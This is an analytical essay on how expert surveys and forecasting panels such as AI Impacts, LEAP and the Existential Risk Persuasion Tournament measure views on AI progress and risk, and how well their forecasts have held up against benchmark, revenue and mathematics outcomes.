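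In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, takes this to suggest that researchers are not concerned about that threat. Karanam describes their main worries as more immediate and varied than stories of extinction imply. The 2026 paper states more carefully that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, which is what the team measured. The answers do not support the stronger conclusion, because a person can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

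The same survey shows how large the difference can be. Tech Brew reports that 77% of respondents ticked misinformation and fake news when they could choose any number of harms from a list. Fewer than 9% named misinformation when an open question asked for their greatest worry. Anyone who saw only the open question might have wrongly concluded that AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation. The ratio between the two figures varies between harms, so we can't use it to correct the figure for existential risk. For the use of personal data without consent, 65% ticked the box and 4% named privacy as their greatest worry.

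The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. Alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. The sample answer under disempowerment describes humans losing power as AI systems become more capable, which AI Impacts would have counted with extinction if it was severe and permanent. All five categories add up to 12%. The true share is somewhat lower, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories, and some worries about alignment have nothing to do with catastrophe. But the team did combine related categories elsewhere, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Treating fears about advanced AI in the same way would have given a figure of up to about 11%. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger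 group worried about control.

Asking experts for their greatest worry about AI measures something different from asking them for a probability. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction this century, and is certain that fake videos are already distorting elections, might well name misinformation as her greatest worry because it is happening now and she can do something about it. Another researcher might put extinction at 1% and name it first because nothing else would be as bad. A person's greatest worry reflects how likely, severe and close a harm seems, and perhaps what was in the news that week, so it can't be converted into a probability.

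Asking whether people agree with a statement gives a different result again. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. According to the paper, this figure understates serious concern about AI's negative effects. When AI Impacts asked for a probability, nearly half of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. The same people could have given all of these results. Many researchers consider a catastrophe possible and will give it a substantial probability if asked, but few bring it up unprompted.

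O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The first complaint is reasonable, but the one about variety applies more to the headlines than to the surveys, because a set of individual probabilities clearly shows disagreement. A question that allows only one worry also hides variety, because it doesn't record a respondent's second concern.

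Unlike AI Impacts' questions, the open question doesn't suggest answers such as "human extinction", so the 3.4% is useful evidence of what researchers think of unprompted. A team could learn more by asking the same people both questions, with the open one first, and then checking how likely those most worried about misinformation think extinction is.

### Why the results cannot be averaged

UCL's 3% and AAAI's 76% are shares of respondents, while the safety leaders' 25% is a median probability. Averaging 3% and 25% gives 14%, which is neither a share of researchers nor a probability. The 2033 date can't be averaged with the other surveys' results either, because neither UCL nor AAAI asked for a date.

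Even when surveys ask for the same kind of number, an analyst who combines them has to choose how to weight them. Suppose an analyst pools the 59 safety leaders with the 655 conference authors in the AI Impacts survey who were asked about the next 100 years. If every person counts equally, the median stays below 10%, because the conference authors outnumber the safety leaders eleven to one. If the two groups count equally, the median is at least 10%. Neither choice is neutral, since the first makes the result depend on the size of each mailing list and the second gives one safety leader as much weight as eleven conference authors.

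Surveys are more informative when they keep the groups separate and ask them all the same question at the same time, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does with experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

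## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: repeated forecasts meant for decision-makers

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About once a month, it sends members five or six questions about AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years. According to its *About FRI*, the institute aims to improve decisions on high-stakes issues, and its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

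In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they recruited the prominent experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They therefore set out to describe a different population from the conference authors in the AI Impacts survey.

### Who is on the panel

The table gives the membership after the first three rounds.

| Group | Members | Where the institute found them |
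|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists, including authors of work on AI and technology |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Research institutions such as RAND and Brookings |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of very accurate forecasters |
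| US public | 1,400 | People who had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies |

Only 280 of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists (7%) completed at least one round. Most of the panel's other experts probably came through colleagues' recommendations. Among superforecasters, 60 of the 67 invited took part.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered the first round but 14% of the target group, while staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the target group. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. The main results hardly changed, which suggests that imbalances in these traits didn't skew them much. But weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as a private conviction that AI will soon matter a great deal.

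Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of rounds, or about $167 per round, compared with the $50 that AI Impacts paid for its questionnaire. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a round, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Members write down their reasons for each forecast, and the institute awards prizes for the best reasons and for accuracy. It tells members in advance exactly what would count as each event happening, so that it can judge accuracy. It also mixes questions about the next year or two with questions about 2040 or later, to check whether people who forecast the near term well have distinctive views on the long term. This check could matter because Todd found that experts had recently underestimated progress.

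### What repeated rounds can show

The AI Impacts date for HLMI moved thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, and the team had to check whether this was only because it had asked different researchers. A panel mostly avoids this problem because an analyst can compare each member's new answer with their old one. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such comparisons may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

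The first comparison used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium"). In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, members gave probabilities for the level AI will have reached by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

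Some members' forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of members raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Two surveys of separate samples would have shown the small rise in the average but not these individual changes. Such large changes in both directions within nine months suggest that individual answers contain a good deal of noise, along with a modest real shift upwards.

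Panels lose members over time, and those who stay may follow AI more closely than those who leave. The number of experts completing a round fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by only 4% between the second and third. The 264 people in the comparison are about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who had taken part by the third round. The institute also publishes its results, so members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's before the next round. This may make the forecasts more accurate, but it makes their errors less independent, and a later convergence of opinion would be hard to interpret.

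### A share of the panel, published as a probability

The first round described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues reported in their white paper, released on 10 November 2025, that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" one a 28% chance.

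LEAP asked the experts to predict what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. It did not ask how likely each scenario was. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

A forecast of a share and a probability can differ greatly. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect overall is

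pa + (1 − p)b.

A forecaster's answer equals the probability she gives rapid progress if she expects the whole panel to judge correctly whether it happened. If she expects a fifth of the panel to get it wrong either way, an answer of 23% means that she gives rapid progress a probability of only 5%. If she expects 70% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody to report it when it doesn't, the same answer means a probability of 33%.

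Bouchard (2025) reported the mistake on an online forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, and illustrated it with an election forecast. A model may predict that a candidate will win 55% of the vote and has a 90% chance of winning the election, but no one can work out the chance of winning from the predicted vote share alone.

One of the white paper's authors replied on the forum to defend the question. No one will officially measure whether progress was "rapid", so a forecast of the scenario itself could never be scored. But the panel can vote in 2030, and the institute can then reward the members who best predicted the vote. The author also argued that a group's verdict is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. This is a good reason to ask the question, but a predicted share of votes is still not the probability of the scenario.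 By 2 December the institute had changed the white paper, which now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits another forum writer, titotal, with helping to persuade the institute.

The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question. The original white paper's main text reported the result as the probability of the scenario, while a footnote said the question asked for the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. Both descriptions were wrong, and if the people who wrote the question could misdescribe it, some respondents probably misread it too. The 23% may therefore be an average of answers to different interpretations of the question.

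Bouchard had earlier objected to the slow scenario, the lowest option available. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less had to choose "slow" anyway, and Bouchard feared that such a high starting point would pull other answers upwards. The white paper's author replied that some respondents believed AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree that much about the present will mean different things by "slow" and "rapid", even when they give the same number.

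Murphy and colleagues had used the 23% to argue that experts expect much less progress than the leaders of AI companies do, but that conclusion doesn't depend on this figure. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, whereas Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

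### What "AGI by 2050" means

In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute again asked about the panel's future opinion, this time asking for a probability. Members estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it does.

The definition of AGI was a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. (A footnote to the institute's announcement has a stricter version, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Anyone who takes the definition from there will attach the dates to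 a more capable machine.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming a majority does come to agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives the overall chance for each year.

| By the end of | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
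| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the median expert gives AGI by 2050 a probability of about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional chance of 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between them reaches it in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

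These overall figures are approximations, because the straight line is a guess about the shape of the curve and the product of two medians may differ from the median of the products. Suppose one panelist gives a 95% chance that the majority will agree before 2100 and, if so, a 90% chance that this happens by 2050. A second gives 80% and 30%, and a third 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the three panelists' overall chances by 2050 are 86%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. The two methods give the same result if every panelist has the same rank on both questions. People who are surest that AGI will come probably tend to expect it soonest, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median.

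The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI and leaves out the condition. The 2047 date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey comes from a curve that includes people who think HLMI will never arrive. The comparable date for the panel is about 2057, ten years later, so comparing 2050 with 2047 makes the two groups' forecasts look closer than they are. The panel's definition of AGI is also less demanding in some ways, since it excludes physical work and allows AGI to cost more than a human worker.

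Part of that difference may come from asking when experts will agree that such machines exist, rather than when the machines will arrive. A panelist who expects suitable machines in 2045 might think most colleagues will take several more years to accept that they exist, and so give a later year. For a government preparing for the effects of such machines, the date of arrival matters more than the date of agreement. Forecasts of agreement also depend on there still being a panel to consult in the second half of the century.

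### Two sources of spread behind one number

For many questions about quantities, members give three figures, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to divide the total variance in the forecasts between members' uncertainty about their own forecasts and their disagreement with one another. Across all such questions in the first three rounds, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

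In one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The headline forecast was 18%. A quarter of experts gave a median of 9% or less, and another quarter gave one of 30% or more. The typical expert was also unsure, with a 25th percentile of 9% and a 75th percentile of 28%. When Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' full forecasts, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from about 7% to 35%.

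The pooled forecast for work hours in 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of its variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty. If all the experts settled on the same middle value but stayed as unsure as they are now, the standard deviation would fall only to about 16 points. Even an official who knew which expert to trust would still have to plan for very different outcomes.

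Most of the disagreement is between people in the same field, so the official also can't reduce it by consulting only one profession. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant.

The range for AGI, 2039 to 2065, probably leaves out the disagreement between experts. When the white paper reports that "the median expert" gives a 25% chance, it is using the median of all the experts' 25% answers. If the institute used the same convention for AGI, the range shows only how unsure a typical expert is. For work hours, the pooled range was about 1.4 times as wide as the typical expert's. If the same ratio applied to AGI, the 26-year range would widen to about 37 years.

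### A date without its reasons

The written reasons for a forecast can change its meaning, but a short summary has little room for them. In the fifth round, the institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a February 2026 blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

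Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that this misrepresents superforecasters. According to the full report, they were among those who most clearly warned that an early win for AI might mean little. The human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, many of them about weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. New systems also take the test every two weeks, so one might pass by luck.

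The complaint about the word "bullish" is fair, since people who expect a machine to pass a test soon may just think the test is easy. But the dates were correct, and the blog post did mention that the achievement's significance was debated. Good Judgment also has a stake in the matter, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute judged that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. The early date therefore looks sound, although that doesn't settle what the test measures.

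### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In the ninth and tenth rounds, members forecast various outcomes first under the slow scenario for AI progress up to 2030 and then under the rapid one. These conditional forecasts may suit decision-makers better than a date for AGI, because a ministry can prepare for both cases without deciding which is more likely.

The ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its later announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), adds the experts' overall estimates for two of the dates.

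| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | – |

A campaigner could accurately quote 10% from this table, and a sceptic could quote 0.08%. The overall figures depend on how likely people think rapid progress is, but the first round's only scenario forecast, the 23%, is not a probability. If slow and rapid progress were the only two possibilities, an overall chance of 2% by 2050 would put the probability of rapid progress at about 25%. The true figure is probably lower because there was also a moderate scenario, and working backwards from medians is unreliable. The institute would do better to ask each member directly how likely rapid progress is.

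The same round showed how strict criteria can exclude events that a policymaker cares about. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute didn't count this, because the models had already been released. Its ruling follows the wording of the question, but an official who wanted to know whether governments would restrict powerful models might reasonably have counted the suspension.

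For the tenth round, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, members forecast AI's possible benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Under rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% in 2050, more than twice their recent rate, while growth in developing economies would stay close to 6%. Forecasters expect people's satisfaction with their lives to barely change in either case.

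The forecasters' reasons may be more useful here than their numbers. Many doubted that new drugs would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because weak health systems and poverty keep those deaths high. A health ministry that read only the medians might put its money into AI drug discovery without considering whether its clinics also need attention.

There is little public evidence that governments use the panel. The institute's announcements of the eighth, ninth and tenth rounds name no government body that has acted on a forecast. Ezra Karger, the white paper's corresponding author, works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, but the paper states that it does not represent the bank's views. RAND's report describes the panel as an improvement in method, but RAND is a policy organisation, not a government body. RAND, Brookings, the Center for Security and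 Emerging Technology and other institutions that write for governments also have staff on the panel, so when they cite it, they are partly citing the opinions of their own researchers and their colleagues.

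## Forecasts that can now be checked

It is too early to check forecasts of AGI by 2050, but experts have also forecast many nearer events, and the dates for some of those have passed. Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. So far, though, people's accuracy about near events has been almost unrelated to their beliefs about distant ones.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

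*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint where someone had given a range.

No such machine existed in 2012, so none of the predictions could yet have come true. Fifteen had already failed and the rest were pending. Armstrong and Sotala therefore looked for indirect signs of skill, such as agreement among experts, and found little. Dates fifty years apart were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33, and the fifteen failed predictions followed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years off is convenient, because it makes the forecaster's work sound relevant but is unlikely to embarrass them during their career.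 (Another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, did badly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.)

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. The database had a column for how each person had reached their date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, and Armstrong and Sotala apparently read it as a list of experts. As a result, five people, including Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Both researchers accept the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers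 and 13% from everyone else. So the groups do differ, and the tendency to predict AI in about twenty years is much weaker among other AI researchers, who most resemble the conference authors in later surveys.

The AI Impacts surveys also don't fit well with the habit of always placing human-level AI twenty years away. Under that habit, the forecast date would move one year later every year. Instead, the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 figure is within the suspicious range, but it reflects a change in respondents' views.

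Armstrong and Sotala's more general argument relies on research into expert judgment rather than on the spreadsheet. They argue that people judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, predictable tasks, and that forecasting AGI meets none of these conditions. Forecasts of when AI will perform particular tasks are a fairer test of expert judgment.

### Scoring the task forecasts of 2016

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Metaculus describes as the mean squared error of a forecast. If pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score over N events is

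(1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Suppose a forecaster gives one event an 80% chance and it happens, then gives another a 30% chance and it doesn't. Her errors are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and her score is the average of the squares, 0.065. Lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% both times would score 0.25, and someone who was 95% sure of an event that didn't happen would score 0.90 on it.

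Levermore (2023) applied this measure to the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which had asked when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. He judged that AI had achieved ten of them by February 2023, while the median answers implied about nine. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.27 if every predicted wait had been one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if every wait had been shorter by the same factor.

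The experts forecast the overall pace of progress well, but did less well on individual tasks. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. AI had achieved four of the eight tasks that the experts gave at least an even chance by then, and six of the other 24. Levermore thinks the experts had some idea of which areas would move fastest, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks raised the score to 0.31. But he shuffled only once, and that shuffle exaggerated the experts' advantage, since the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 by his scoring rule.

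With so few tasks, a single judgment can change the score. Rethink Priorities, where Levermore worked, notes that he changed his mind about two tasks after publishing and that the score went from 0.19 to 0.21. One of them, beating people at StarCraft, can't have affected the score, because the experts' forecast counted as 50%, which gives the same error whether or not AI had achieved the task. The whole change came from the other task, which was for AI to concisely explain its own play in a game. Levermore thought the number of achieved tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He also rounded most of the experts' probabilities down instead of reading them off a curve, which made the experts look more cautious than they were.

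Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics. They had given AI an even chance of writing good Python code within ten years, and it took less than seven. AI still couldn't fold laundry as well as people in early 2023, though they had given it an even chance of doing so within five and a half years. Someone who adjusts a timeline for past errors would thus need different adjustments for office work and physical work.

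Metaculus has a longer record, though people disagree about how good it is. One analysis found that its crowd had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions about AI, barely better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus replied that this analysis covered only a small share of its questions. Its own analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones found that the crowd clearly beat simple baselines.

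### Four months of argument in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to test whether people who disagree about catastrophe can persuade one another. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, biology, nuclear war and other dangers. The organisers put them in teams, had each team write up its main arguments, and paid for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

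According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in each field gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The gap was widest on AI. The tournament also asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave a median probability of 20.5% that he would do so by 2050, compared with 46% among AI experts. Only five AI experts answered that question, but a wider group of about a dozen experts gave almost the same figure.

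Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already think when they face little risk of an embarrassing correction. In line with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

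Participants who commented on the announcement had more practical explanations. The discussion took place in written comment threads among mostly anonymous usernames, and one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many people who might have changed their minds or someone else's had left. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups differed in more than their knowledge. Their failure to converge is good evidence that exchanging written arguments doesn't settle this disagreement, but weaker evidence that no other method could settle it.

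### Who was right about AI by 2025

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned AI performance. Three were about the scores of language models on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did to the required standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

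| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes, having given each at least twice the probability that the superforecasters had. The four results are far from independent, because all of them came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, therefore overstates the evidence. The experts also did poorly. On the Olympiad question, their forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 (lower is better) and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, while a forecast of 50%, which expresses complete ignorance, would have scored 0.25.

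Across the full set of 38 questions, which also covered biological and nuclear weapons and climate technology, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 60 times too high, and superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Experts expected more from both AI and climate technology than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI could come from knowing the subject, or partly from a general optimism about technology that happened to suit the years 2022 to 2025.

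Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. A government that wants a forecast for the next year or two should at least check the current trend before paying for a panel of forecasters.

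An earlier experiment on AI benchmarks had a similar outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but they were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. The AI researchers improved when they answered similar questions after seeing their earlier errors, which fits Armstrong and Sotala's point about feedback.

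The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. This hasn't worked so far. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero. This may be partly because the forecasters most and least worried about AI had not disagreed much about the near future, giving surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people make the same forecast for 2025, checking it doesn't help decide which of them is right about 2100.

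### The standing panel's first misses

Some forecasts by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have quickly proved wrong. In its fourth round, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, members forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

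The miss was smaller than the percentages suggest, because the hard section had only 15 problems. As a reader pointed out, 33% means five solved problems and 14% about two. Until then, the best models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. An expert who knew this might have guessed that a single model would soon solve three or four. Still, the institute has confirmed that the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2026 was less than half the true figure. Some panelists did expect rapid progress, with a quarter of the superforecasters forecasting at least 60% by 2030.

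The eighth round, in April and May 2026, asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. The highest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

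The May result also suggests that their longer forecast may be too slow. The median expert gave an even chance that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the May result, and the publication of a single model had just doubled the figure. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts this time, unlike in 2022.

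### Right about benchmarks, wrong about revenue

Forecasters who expect rapid progress did better at predicting 2025 benchmark results. At the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. They were an unusual group, in that half expected HLMI by 2030 and three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

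| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
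| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median answer was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, and combining the two groups largely cancelled these errors.

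The revenue forecasts had the largest error. Some of it came from the questionnaire, which used an old figure for OpenAI and so gave the companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could give a range that they were 80% confident would contain the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

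The survey's forecasts about risk were no better than chance. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks in three areas during the year. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to draw much from. The worst miss was on weapons, where forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats and overlooked how much a model might help a beginner with known ones.

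The forecasters did worst on money, weapons and public opinion, which officials care about more than benchmark scores. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so no single correction would have fixed both errors. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters lacked good past data on such effects, and recommends collecting more.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the standing panel also made a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million per solution. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one by 2040.

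Little more than a year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted the result. Another of the seven prize problems may have been solved earlier. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

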